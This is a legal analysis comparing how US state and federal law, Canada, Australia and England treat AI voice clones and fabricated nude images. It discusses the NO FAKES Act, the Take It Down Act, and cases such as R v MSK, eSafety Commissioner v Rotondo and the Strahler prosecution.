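| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Protects anyone's voice, including a simulation, and not only against advertisers | Yes, if the tool's primary purpose or function is making unauthorised likenesses | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects the use |
| Illinois amendments | Cover replicas in recordings and videos, not only in advertising | Only if they materially help someone they know is infringing | Exempt |
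| Section 50-f (New York) | Covers replicas of dead performers in scripted works and musical performances | No | Exempt, and a clear disclaimer is also a defence |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Would create a national right against distributing a replica | Yes, if the tool is primarily designed for unauthorised replicas of real people | Exempt |

In 2024, California made contract terms unenforceable if they let a company replace a performer's work with a replica without describing the replica's intended uses, unless the performer had a lawyer or a union agreement. This protects people who click through broad terms. Fiverr's standard terms gave buyers all intellectual property rights in most kinds of work, but narrower rights in voice-overs.

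The ELVIS Act is more technology-neutral than its reputation suggests. A person can produce a "simulation" of a voice, so the Act could apply to Midler's backing singer, and Midler would not have to prove that she was widely known. U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) is AI-specific in the broad sense. It limits a digital replica to a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation, which excludes human mimics. That protects impressionists, but it also lets an advertiser avoid the law by hiring one.

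Working actors face a further difficulty with both. Each requires the voice to be readily identifiable as a particular person's, and a defendant could argue that the public doesn't know who Lehrman is. Oetken accepted statements from people in the industry who recognised the clones. Courts should probably do the same under the newer laws, because otherwise the new right would exclude the people whose work is easiest to replace.

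The toolmaker clauses matter less in a case like Lovo's, because Lovo made and sold the clones itself and a claim against it would not depend on its liability as a supplier. They matter more when a customer uploads somebody else's recording to a cloning service. A service with many consenting users could then argue, often correctly, that unauthorised copying was not its primary purpose.

### The NO FAKES Act in Congress

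The bill has support from both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, its lead Republican sponsor, tried to move it through the full Senate, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it on his own, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. If it passes, it will override future state laws on digital replicas, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Blackburn's office.

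Most of the objections to the NO FAKES Act concern its system for removing material. A platform would be liable for hosting a replica that it knows is unauthorised. *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult-entertainment industry's trade association, puts the maximum liability at $25,000 per work for a platform that follows the bill's removal procedures and $750,000 for one that does not. Those procedures include digital fingerprinting to stop people from reposting the same material. A fingerprint can identify a copied clip, but it does not show whether someone is using the clip to deceive people or to report on the deception.

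In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) calls the bill "another layer of internet censorship" that fails to target the real privacy harms. The 2026 version partly addresses this criticism by letting people file a counter-notice to contest the removal of material they posted. The platform must then restore the material unless the complainant sues within 14 days, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But if a parody of a candidate is removed a week before an election, it could stay down until after the vote. The Free Speech Coalition also objects that a counter-notice needs a notarised physical signature, which copyright law does not require. Anyone who knowingly files a false counter-notice would owe at least $25,000.

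Another objection to a property right is that people can sell it, or sign it away when they are young and need the work. Oetken raised this danger when he rejected the trademark claim. He cited a case in which Jacques Cousteau had assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which successfully asserted trademark claims against his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her own business. The Copyright Office had recommended letting people license their replicas but not give up the right permanently. Earlier versions of the NO FAKES Act followed that advice and limited a living person's licence to ten years, though an actor could still have to compete with a copy of her own voice for that long.

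## Fabricated nude images under the laws of Australia, Canada and England

Judge Oetken read "voice" in New York's privacy statute to include a cloned voice, but two Canadian judges did not read "visual recording" in Canada's Criminal Code to include fake nude pictures. The Code made it an offence to share a visual recording of a person without consent, and a fabricated nude does not record anyone's body. Australian and English laws cover a picture that *appears* to show a person, so they can apply even if the body is someone else's or does not exist.

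### Two rulings in Canada

Canada's Parliament made it an offence to share intimate images without consent after the suicides of two young women, Rehtaeh Parsons and Amanda Todd, whose intimate images had spread online. The offence, section 162.1 of the Criminal Code, took effect in March 2015. An intimate image had to be "a visual recording of a person made by any means" in which the person was nude or engaged in explicit sexual activity. The person also had to have a reasonable expectation of privacy, both when the recording was made and when the offence was committed.

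In October 2025 a judge in Burlington, Ontario, ruled in the case of a man who had allegedly sent pictures of his wife to a stranger on Snapchat. According to CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife* (2025), one showed her in a bra, which was not enough nudity for the offence. The other showed her head superimposed on another woman's naked body. Justice Brian Puddington called such conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene" but held that it was not a crime under section 162.1, because the picture did not show the wife's own body.

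In *R v MSK* (Duffy, 2026), a Halifax case, Judge Bronwyn Duffy applied the same words to AI-altered pictures. The accused had copied pictures of five women, whom he knew from high school, from their social media accounts and used apps called Undress and Clothoff.io to make the women look naked. He sent the results to two of the women and to a third person. He pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture, so the only question left for trial was whether the pictures were intimate images. In March 2026, Duffy held that they were not and acquitted him on the intimate-image charge.

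Duffy found the privacy test met, because a woman who posts an ordinary clothed photograph can reasonably expect that nobody will turn it into a nude. But the prosecution lost over the meaning of "recording". It had relied on a 2021 ruling in which Ontario's appeal court treated a FaceTime call as a recording even if nobody could replay it, because a narrower reading would have tied the law to outdated technology. The defence answered that FaceTime transmits what a camera captures, whereas an AI model generates a body that no camera has captured.

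Duffy also considered law professor Robert Diab's argument that it makes little sense to punish someone for sharing a grainy real picture but not a convincing doctored one. She accepted that the pictures had harmed the women. But Canadian courts resolve a genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and people are entitled to know in advance what is criminal. She thought generative AI was too large a change for a judge to fit into the old definition.

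A bill to amend the definition was already before Parliament, which counted against the prosecution. Duffy asked why Parliament would add deepfakes to the offence if the offence already covered them. Lovo had made a similar argument about New York's law on dead performers and lost, but Lovo was defending a civil suit. In a criminal case, defendants have a good argument when the government has announced a gap in the law and not yet closed it. The prosecution replied, correctly, that legislatures often amend a statute merely to make it clearer, but Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), a government summary of the reforms, states that the old offence "does not apply to sexual deepfakes".

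### Neutral drafting or camera drafting

The ministers who introduced section 162.1 wanted it to keep up with new technology, but its drafters assumed that an offender would use some kind of camera. The phrase "made by any means" allows for any device, from a film camera to a video call. The result must still be a recording, though, which requires something to record. The privacy test makes the same assumption when it refers to "the time of the recording".

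Canada's Criminal Code already had wording better suited to fakes in its definition of child pornography, which covers any "visual representation". Duffy cited two cases in which courts had sentenced people for deepfakes under that definition. Both defendants had pleaded guilty, so neither case tested the wording, but scholars on both sides of the argument over section 162.1 agree that the definition covers fakes. England went further in 1994 by extending its law on indecent images of children to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made.

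The problem was also foreseeable. In June 2013 a working group advising Canada's justice ministers warned that altered images could give defendants an easy defence, and said the offence should not require an unaltered image. Duffy said that in 2015 the abilities of today's AI were "the stuff of fancy". That fairly describes Clothoff.io, but making the Burlington picture only required pasting a head onto a body, which people could do long before computers.

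The Canadian gap therefore results mainly from wording that assumes the use of a camera. Supporters of AI-specific laws can still draw support from it, because the drafters believed that they had written a broad law and Canadians had to wait ten years for a court to rule otherwise. A law that mentioned synthetic images would have removed the doubt at once, as would the words "or appears to show".

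The gap was also narrower than the headlines suggested, since the Halifax accused still has two convictions under older, general offences. Harassment fit his conduct because he sent pictures to the women themselves. The charge would fit much less well if a man secretly sent a stranger one fabricated image of his wife.

### Canada's amendment

The Online Harms Act of 2024, the first federal attempt at a remedy, would have required platforms to remove convincing fake nude images, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in 2025. Its successor, Bill C-16, became law on 18 June 2026. Justice Minister Sean Fraser had told MPs that people were "using new technologies to commit old crimes", according to openparliament.ca.

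The amended section, in Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), has applied since 18 July 2026. It keeps the old definition for real recordings and adds a second one for a "visual representation" of an identifiable person, made by electronic or mechanical means, "including by means of artificial intelligence software". This is a mixed law that names AI only as an example, so the clause also covers the Burlington picture if it was convincing enough. The amendment doubled the maximum sentence to ten years and made it an offence to threaten to share an image.

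MPs widened the bill in committee to cover people who appear "nearly nude". Narcity's *MPs amend bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes* reports that the original text might not have covered many of the pictures that X's chatbot Grok produced in early 2026, such as edits that put women in see-through bikinis. The change also applies to real photographs, and might have altered the result for the wife's picture in a bra.

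The new definition applies only if the picture is "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person". The law blog privacylawyer.ca (2026) explained that this excludes cartoonish or obviously poor fakes, and that a broader definition would have to take account of freedom of expression. But an offender who labels a realistic video "AI-generated", or posts it on a site where every video is a deepfake, can argue that nobody was likely to be fooled. A court could answer that the test concerns the picture, not the caption. No reported case has decided the point.

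### Rotondo's twelve videos

An Australian case shows why the label should not matter. Anthony Rotondo posted 12 sexual deepfakes of six Australian women on a website devoted to such material. He found a picture of each woman online, uploaded it to a service that made her appear nude, and saved the result. According to *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (Longbottom, 2025), one of the women complained that she felt "violated, vulnerable and completely without agency" even though the video was "clearly" fake. Clare McGlynn, a British law professor who gave expert evidence, said the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the images, not only from viewers believing they are real.

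Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 forbids posting an intimate image without consent if the poster or the person in it ordinarily lives in Australia. The Act defines an intimate image as one that "depicts, or appears to depict" a person in a private state, such as being undressed or engaged in a sexual act. That wording doesn't mention AI, but it covered Rotondo's videos and was in force before he posted the first of them on 15 November 2022.

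The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, emailed Rotondo on 5 May 2023 and ordered him to have the first two videos removed. He replied the same evening: "I am not a resident of Australia. The removal notice means nothing to me." He then posted six more videos, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. The commissioner fined him twice, A$3,300 each time, and he did not pay.

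In October 2023 he came to Australia on holiday. The commissioner sued him nine days after he arrived, and Queensland police arrested him eight days later over other matters. He gave the regulator his login details from custody so that its staff could take the videos down. By then the first two videos had been online for almost a year. Justice Longbottom accepted that the videos would probably never have come down without his cooperation.

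Rotondo represented himself. He admitted the breaches but argued that the women should first have to win a defamation case. Longbottom rejected this because the Act punishes the posting of the image, whether or not it defames anyone. On 26 September 2025 she ordered him to pay A$343,500.

| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Six videos posted before the notice | A$93,500 |
| Six videos posted after the notice | A$210,000 |
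| Ignoring the removal notice | A$20,000 |
| Ignoring a further order to delete images and post no more | A$20,000 |

Each day that Rotondo ignored the removal notice counted separately, so the theoretical maximum penalty for that alone was more than A$26 million. He said he had no money but offered no proof. The judge still accepted that he was not well off and set the total penalty below the A$400,000 to A$450,000 that the commissioner had requested.

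### Why Australia added a crime

The Online Safety Act let a regulator fine Rotondo but not imprison him. Sharing "private sexual material" was a federal crime in Australia, but the definition of that material depended on whether the person depicted was in circumstances that carried an expectation of privacy. As in Canada, this wording fit a real scene much better than an invented one.

In 2024 Parliament replaced that crime with a new one, in an act whose title refers to "deepfake sexual material". The title is misleading because the offence covers both real and fabricated material, whether or not someone used technology to create or alter it. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the sender also made or altered the material. Australia needed the new offence because the words "appears to depict" were in its civil law's definition but not its criminal law's. The offence came too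 late to apply to Rotondo's videos.

### England's sharing offence

England's original wording was the least helpful of the three for prosecuting fabricated images. Its 2015 offence of disclosing private sexual images expressly excluded a picture that was private and sexual only because someone had altered it. Canadian prosecutors could argue about the meaning of "recording", but this exclusion left English prosecutors with no similar argument. The offence also required an intention to cause distress, so it did not cover someone who shared a real picture as a joke.

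The Law Commission, an independent body that advises the government on reform, reviewed this law at the government's request. The summary of its report, *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), mentions one website for virtually stripping women that received 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021. The commission reasoned that sharing intimate images without consent violates a person's sexual autonomy, privacy and dignity, whatever the motive. It therefore proposed a basic offence that requires no proof of motive, and more serious offences for people who want to humiliate the victim or obtain sexual gratification. The recommendations, which Barnold Law (2022) reproduces, would cover an image created "by digital or non-digital means" if it appears to be an intimate image of a person.

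In England, section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, in force since 31 January 2024, makes it an offence to share without consent a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, unless the sharer reasonably believes that the person consents. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison, and the more serious ones up to two years. Threatening to share a picture is an offence even if the picture does not exist. Under section 66A, a photograph includes any image that appears to be one, whether made with computer graphics "or in any other way".

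The English test avoids the problem with labels because it depends on whether an image looks like a photograph. A deepfake can look like a photograph of a woman even to a viewer who knows it is fake, so a caption saying it is fake should not help the person who posted it. A pencil caricature of a naked politician doesn't look like a photograph and remains lawful.

### Making, requesting and supplying

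The commission had advised against making it a crime to create a fake without sharing it. This contrasted oddly with its own proposal for real pictures, under which a man who secretly photographed a naked woman would commit an offence even if he never showed the picture to anyone. The practical argument for the commission's position is that police seldom learn of an image that nobody has shared, and would have to search private devices to find it.

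Parliament still went further in section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Asking is an offence even if nobody creates the image, and regardless of where the person asked is located. Prosecutors may bring a case up to three years after the offence, provided they act within six months of having enough evidence, which helps victims who discover an image long after it was made.

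The government did not bring these offences into force until 6 February 2026. The minister, Baroness Levitt, explained in January 2026 that the criminal justice system had needed time to prepare, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), attributes the government's eventual action to public anger over Grok.

Since 29 June 2026, England has also made it a crime to make or supply a "thing" for use in generating purported intimate images, with up to three years in prison under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the supplier was providing it for that use. Having many innocent users helps a maker less under this test than under Tennessee's primary-purpose test for voice cloning, at least if the maker knows that customers keep using the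 product to make fake nudes. The maker has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable steps to prevent fakes without consent.

### The three countries compared

| | Australia (federal law) | Canada | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a fake clearly covered from | Before November 2022 (civil); 2024 (criminal) | July 2026 | January 2024 |
| People the law covers | Those who share or threaten to share | Those who share or threaten to share | Those who share, threaten, make or request; suppliers of tools |
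| Making a fake without sharing it | Not covered, though some states punish it | Not covered | Covered since February 2026 |
| Longest sentence for sharing a fake | Seven years | Ten years | Two years |

The Australian women had a usable law on the day Rotondo posted his first video, although they waited almost three years for a judgment. The Halifax women received their pictures between November 2023 and February 2024, more than two years before Canada amended its offence, and the amendment cannot apply to earlier conduct. English victims of fakes waited nearly nine years after the 2015 offence began for a law that covered them. Duffy noted that an English court had since applied the new law in a case where a man went to jail for sharing deepfakes.

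Norma Pell's former employee would commit an offence in England as soon as he made the nude picture of her, but in Canada only when he sent it around the office. If a colleague found the picture on his computer before he had sent it to anyone, English police could act, but Canadian police would need evidence of a threat or some other crime.

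## The Take It Down Act and the Strahler prosecution

England and Australia each use one definition for real and fabricated nudes, because a picture only has to appear to show someone. The US Congress instead created two offences in the Take It Down Act, one for authentic pictures and one for fakes. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and both offences took effect immediately. The Act also requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a complaint, but it gave them a year to prepare.

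Most states already punished people for sharing real intimate images without consent, and some, including New York, had extended their laws to fakes. Federal law had let victims sue since 2022, but it did not make the sharing a crime or mention fakes. Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, traces the pressure for a federal criminal law to late 2023, when reports emerged of high-school students using nudification tools on classmates. One victim, Elliston Berry, was 14.

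### Two parallel offences

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish either kind of picture of an identifiable person through an online service. When that person is an adult, the prosecution must also prove that the publisher intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. It must prove that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it is not a matter of public concern. The two offences differ as follows.

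| | Authentic picture | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Further elements for an adult | The publisher knew or should have known that the person expected privacy when someone made or obtained the picture | The person did not consent to publication, and a reasonable viewer could not tell the picture from an authentic one |
| Publishing a picture of an adult | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
| Threatening to publish a picture of an adult | Up to 2 years | Up to 18 months |
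| Publishing a picture of a minor | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a picture of a minor | Up to 3 years | Up to 30 months |

When the person depicted is a minor, prosecutors do not have to prove harm or a lack of consent, but they must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to gratify someone's sexual desire.

The different elements for adults don't assume that a camera took the picture, the assumption that defeated the Canadian prosecutions. For a fake, Congress required a lack of consent to publication instead of an expectation of privacy when the picture was made. A digital forgery can be made with "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means", so the offence also covers pasting a head onto another body in an ordinary photo editor. The Act is a mixed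 law that names AI only as an example, as Canada's amended definition does.

The shorter sentences for threatening to publish a fake are harder to justify. A woman who gets such a threat may not know whether the sender has a real picture of her, and she has the same reason to fear publication either way. Having separate offences also means that prosecutors may have to charge both in the alternative when nobody can tell whether a picture is real, a problem they would not have in England.

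Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court could take the word to mean making something generally known, which would exclude sending a picture to one other person. At least one federal court, in a case about a different provision, has read publishing more broadly to include private messages on Twitter. The Burlington husband, who allegedly sent his fake to a single stranger, would have a stronger argument that he did not publish it than Norma Pell's enemy, who sent his around a whole office.

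### Fakes that fool nobody

A digital forgery must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" when a reasonable person views it as a whole. This excludes drawings, caricatures and crude composites, which protects a good deal of satire, but it may also exclude some of the pictures that hurt people most. One of the women in Anthony Rotondo's videos felt violated even though she found hers "clearly" fake. If an American jury also found the video clearly fake, it would have to acquit.

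Labels cause more difficulty under the Take It Down Act than in England, where the test is whether an image looks like a photograph. An American defendant can argue that a viewer who sees the picture "as a whole" also sees the caption labeling it as fake. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of fakes sue, uses the same "indistinguishable" test, but under the version the Senate passed, a picture counts as a forgery regardless of any label or the setting in which it appears. The Take It Down Act has no such clause, and a defendant could point to the contrast if the bill becomes law.

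The Act also uses the definition of an intimate picture from the 2022 civil claim, which requires nudity or sexual activity. Neither offence therefore covers edits that put a woman in a bikini, like many of those that led Canadian MPs to add the words "nearly nude".

### A campaign of harassment in Ohio

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. He harassed at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used more than 100 web-based models. He sent real and fake nude pictures of the women to them and to people they knew. One woman's co-workers received fake videos of her having sex with her father. He demanded nude photographs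 from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate fakes of their daughters if they refused.

Beck reports that one of the women, who had been dating Strahler, at first did not know who was sending the messages. He posed as a sympathetic friend, writing that he would "sacrifice my life" to keep her safe. Two days after she went to the police in the suburb of Hilliard, officers questioned him, and they say he admitted sending the messages. He was charged with a municipal offence and ordered not to contact her. About three months later, her co-workers began to receive pictures, and she got calls that appeared to come from her bosses' numbers. A search of his phone led police to two more women he had dated.

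Strahler also used the faces of boys from his community to make videos of child sexual abuse. He created more than 700 images of real and animated people and posted them to a website that prosecutors described as dedicated to such abuse. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone for nudity, violence or morphed child abuse.

Strahler pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, and on 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. The first three counts in the table rest on older laws that apply whether or not AI is used. The maximum sentences shown are the general ones for a first offender.

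| Count | Origin of the offence | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberstalking, first count | 1996 stalking law, later extended to online conduct | 5 years |
| Cyberstalking, second count | The same law | 5 years |
| Producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse | 2003 obscenity law | 20 years, with a minimum of 5 |
| Publishing digital forgeries of an adult | Take It Down Act, 2025 | 2 years |

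The older counts carried up to 30 years if served consecutively, so the judge could have imposed the same 15-year sentence without the new Act. Without the 2003 law, the remaining counts would have allowed no more than 12 years. After the sentencing, US attorney Dominick Gerace said that "thanks to this new law" his office could show offenders they would not get away with posting such material, WHIO reported. As an explanation of the sentence's length, that gives the new law far too much credit, because its maximum was less than a seventh of the 15 years.

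Congress designed the Act to leave the most serious material to older statutes. Both of its offences exclude pictures that already count as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child abuse. Its three-year maximum sentence for pictures of minors therefore applies mainly to nudes that are degrading but not explicit enough for the older statutes.

The new count also covered only a small part of what Strahler did to the women. The Constitution forbids punishing conduct that was not a crime when it took place, so the count could concern only forgeries he published between 19 May 2025 and his arrest in June. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to apply the "indistinguishable" test. One of the women thought the fake pictures looked glossy and mismatched, with a body unlike hers. A defence lawyer could have used this to argue that the pictures failed the test, though a prosecutor could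 have answered that a reasonable viewer does not know her body as well as she does.

The new offence did give the prosecution a way to punish publication by itself. Cyberstalking requires a course of conduct, an intention such as harassing or intimidating someone, and a victim who suffers substantial emotional distress or has reason to fear serious harm. Strahler's campaign plainly met these requirements, but a stranger who posts one fake of a woman and never contacts her may not.

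### Later cases

The next prosecutions look much more like that. On 20 May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced separate charges against two men. Neither had been convicted when Beck described their cases. A 51-year-old from New Jersey allegedly uploaded AI-generated videos of politicians, actresses and musicians to an adult website, where his page had at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him by comparing his profile picture with his driving-licence records. A 20-year-old from Texas allegedly published about 113 albums of at least 50 women, including one album based on yearbook graduation pictures.

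Cyberstalking charges are a poor fit for these allegations because the men were allegedly entertaining an audience rather than pursuing the women. Obscenity law might cover some of the videos if they were explicit and offensive enough, but it does not depend on whether the woman depicted consented. The Take It Down Act fills the gap left by these laws, but it would have done so equally well without the words "artificial intelligence".

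In June the government also used the Act to seize two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, after a tip from Italian authorities. The sites allegedly carried forgeries of politicians, journalists, athletes and several countries' first ladies. French police had arrested a man in Nice on suspicion of helping to run them. Both sites' names include "fake", so a defendant in a case about their content would have good reason to raise the argument about labels. The victims' fame alone should not help the defendant, because the thing the picture shows must itself be a matter of public concern, and a politician's invented sex life is not.

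### Fabricated children and the First Amendment

The obscenity law that accounted for most of Strahler's possible sentence exists because the Supreme Court struck down a broader law in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The broader law was a federal ban on pictures that merely appeared to show children in sexual conduct. Governments may ban real child pornography, even when it is not legally obscene, because making it involves abusing a child. The Court held that this reason does not apply to computer-generated pictures made without any child, or to films in which adults play teenagers.

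Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code. It applies to any obscene depiction of child sexual abuse, including drawings and cartoons, even if the child does not exist. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, which the Supreme Court defines as material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts it in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Legislators had computer graphics and cartoons in mind, but the statute also covers such images made by a 2026 image generator, without amendment.

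Private possession is the main exception. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, relied on that decision after prosecutors accused him of using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make obscene pictures of children. In February 2025, Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge in *United States v. Anderegg* but kept the production and distribution charges. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin.

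*Anderegg* would not have helped Strahler, because he posted his pictures, and it does not threaten the Take It Down Act, whose main offences require publication. It matters more to a state that wants to copy England's offence of making a fake without sharing it. Such a state could argue that *Stanley* concerned obscene films and a viewer's own morals, whereas a fake nude of a real woman also injures her. That argument is reasonable, but the injury is harder to prove if nobody else sees the picture.

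### From private facts to invented ones

In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court did not rule on pictures in which a computer adds a real child's face, though it noted that they affect the interests of real children. The federal appeals court that covers Ohio ruled on such pictures in *Doe v. Boland* (2012). A lawyer preparing evidence for defendants in child pornography cases had altered innocent photographs of two girls so that the girls appeared to be having sex. The court upheld damages of $300,000 because the girls were identifiable and the pictures could harm their reputations and emotional health, even though nobody had abused them to make the pictures.

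The closest precedents for adults concern real pictures. The supreme courts of six states have upheld laws against sharing them without consent, and most applied strict scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), a Minnesota man used his former girlfriend's passwords to get a video of her with another man, sent it to 44 people and posted it online. Minnesota's supreme court held that the state had a compelling interest in preventing the harm such disclosures cause, and that the law was narrow enough because it required intent, a lack of consent and a reasonable expectation of privacy.

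The facts of *People v. Austin* (2019) were less favorable to the prosecution. Bethany Austin had found another woman's nude pictures among messages to her fiancé, and after the couple separated, she included some in a letter to relatives explaining the breakup. The Supreme Court of Illinois still upheld the law. It applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, partly because it saw the law as protecting privacy, like the rules on medical records.

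That comparison fits a fake poorly because a fabricated nude, unlike a leaked medical record, reveals nothing true about the woman's body. *Casillas* is more useful to a prosecutor because much of its reasoning concerns the effects on victims, and a fake that people believe can cause fear, humiliation and the loss of a job. The Take It Down Act also requires proof of a lack of consent and of actual or intended harm, and it excludes matters of public concern.

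A convincing fake can also be compared with defamation, because it makes a false statement about what someone has done. In *United States v. Alvarez*, the justices who supplied the deciding votes were willing to accept laws against lies that cause specific harm. On this reasoning, the "indistinguishable" test helps the statute survive a First Amendment challenge, because it limits the offence to pictures that viewers could mistake for real.

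The same reasoning makes the DEFIANCE Act's clause on labels riskier. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a parody advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a television preacher, described having sex with his mother. Nobody could reasonably have taken the parody as fact, so someone who posts a realistic fake labelled "not real" would cite that case. The best answer is that a sexual picture can degrade the person in it whether or not viewers believe it, which is how the Law Commission justified England's offence. American courts have rarely had to decide whether that harm is enough to justify restricting speech, so the clause gives victims stronger protection on a less settled legal basis.

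### The 48-hour duty

Platforms have had to comply with the Act's removal rules since 19 May 2026. These rules cover websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, and any site that regularly publishes intimate pictures without consent. A person who finds such a picture sends a signed request with enough information to locate it, a short statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, and her contact details. The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours, and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about.

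The word "identical" limits the duty considerably. Cropping a picture makes a new version, and a nudification tool can make another fake in a minute, so the victim may have to send a new request each time. The Act does not require platforms to use hashing, which gives a file a digital fingerprint, but the FTC's guidance for businesses encourages it so that platforms can catch material they have already removed.

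The platforms' duty to remove images may not cover fakes. Congress used the term "digital forgery" in the criminal offences but only "intimate visual depiction" in the removal provisions. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court could infer from the two terms that platforms have to remove only real pictures. This doubt exists only because Congress wrote separate offences for fakes. Lovo lost a similar argument about New York's privacy law. The Act's definition of a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction is a good answer to the argument, and the FTC treats fakes as covered.

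The Take It Down Act gives victims no express right to sue, and the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* points out that both sides could now cite the Act in a dispute over whether the 2022 civil claim covers fakes. If a platform ignores a victim's removal request, she can complain to the FTC but may not be able to sue the platform.

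### False requests and private messages

A platform that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If refusing a doubtful request carries a 1 per cent chance of that penalty, the expected cost is about $531, while removing one picture costs almost nothing. The Act also shields platforms from claims over good-faith removals when unlawful publication is apparent, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Unlike American copyright law, the Act does not let the person who posted the picture contest the removal, and it sets no penalty for a false request.

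*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the removal duty may extend to more material than the criminal offences do, and the Act's wording supports this. If a woman protests topless in a public square, publishing a news photograph of her is not a crime under the Act, because she exposed herself voluntarily and the protest is a matter of public concern. The removal provisions contain neither exception, so she or a person claiming to act for her could ask a platform to delete the photograph. Tech Policy Press's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* raises a similar concern about lawful, consensual sexual material. Trump added to critics' concerns in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself because nobody was treated worse online.

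Congress excluded email and broadband providers from the Act but not encrypted messaging services, and the FTC lists messaging among the services that the Act may cover. A company that encrypts messages from one user's phone to another's cannot read them, so it cannot search for copies of a reported image. It might argue that a private conversation is not a "forum", or that it has complied reasonably by doing what it can with the account named in the complaint. If a court rejected those arguments, the company might have to weaken its encryption or scan pictures on users' phones before sending them.

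The Act's sponsors, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have mostly answered objections by talking about victims. Cruz has often told how Elliston Berry's pictures stayed on Snapchat for months until his office intervened. After Strahler's plea, Cruz said that "Big Tech can no longer turn a blind eye", and Klobuchar spoke of children who had killed themselves over such images, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction* (2026). The harm to victims is a strong argument for a deadline, since a fake can spread through a school in a day, but it isn't a reason to leave out a counter-notice. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and let the person who posted the picture object after its removal, with the picture staying down while someone checked.

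The Act's wording protects platforms somewhat more than critics acknowledge. The FTC can penalise a platform only if it receives a valid request and fails to "reasonably comply", so a platform that rejects an obviously false request has a defence. Platforms may also claim immunity under Section 230, since Congress did not specify how the removal duty affects it. That argument is weaker, because a duty to remove users' content would be almost pointless if Section 230 blocked its enforcement.

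### The first months of enforcement

Before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). The day after the deadline, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. The removal duty is hard to apply to these companies unless they also publish what their customers make. Minnesota has banned such tools directly. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which invites complaints from people who have waited more than 48 hours for removal. These steps towards enforcement do not show how the FTC will treat a platform that contests a removal request.

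Funding may limit how many cases the FTC can bring. Biometric Update's *FTC chief warns deepfake takedown law requires urgent infrastructure overhaul* reports that in May 2025 Ferguson and the chairman of a House subcommittee agreed the agency would need more staff and resources, though its budget was flat at $425.7 million.

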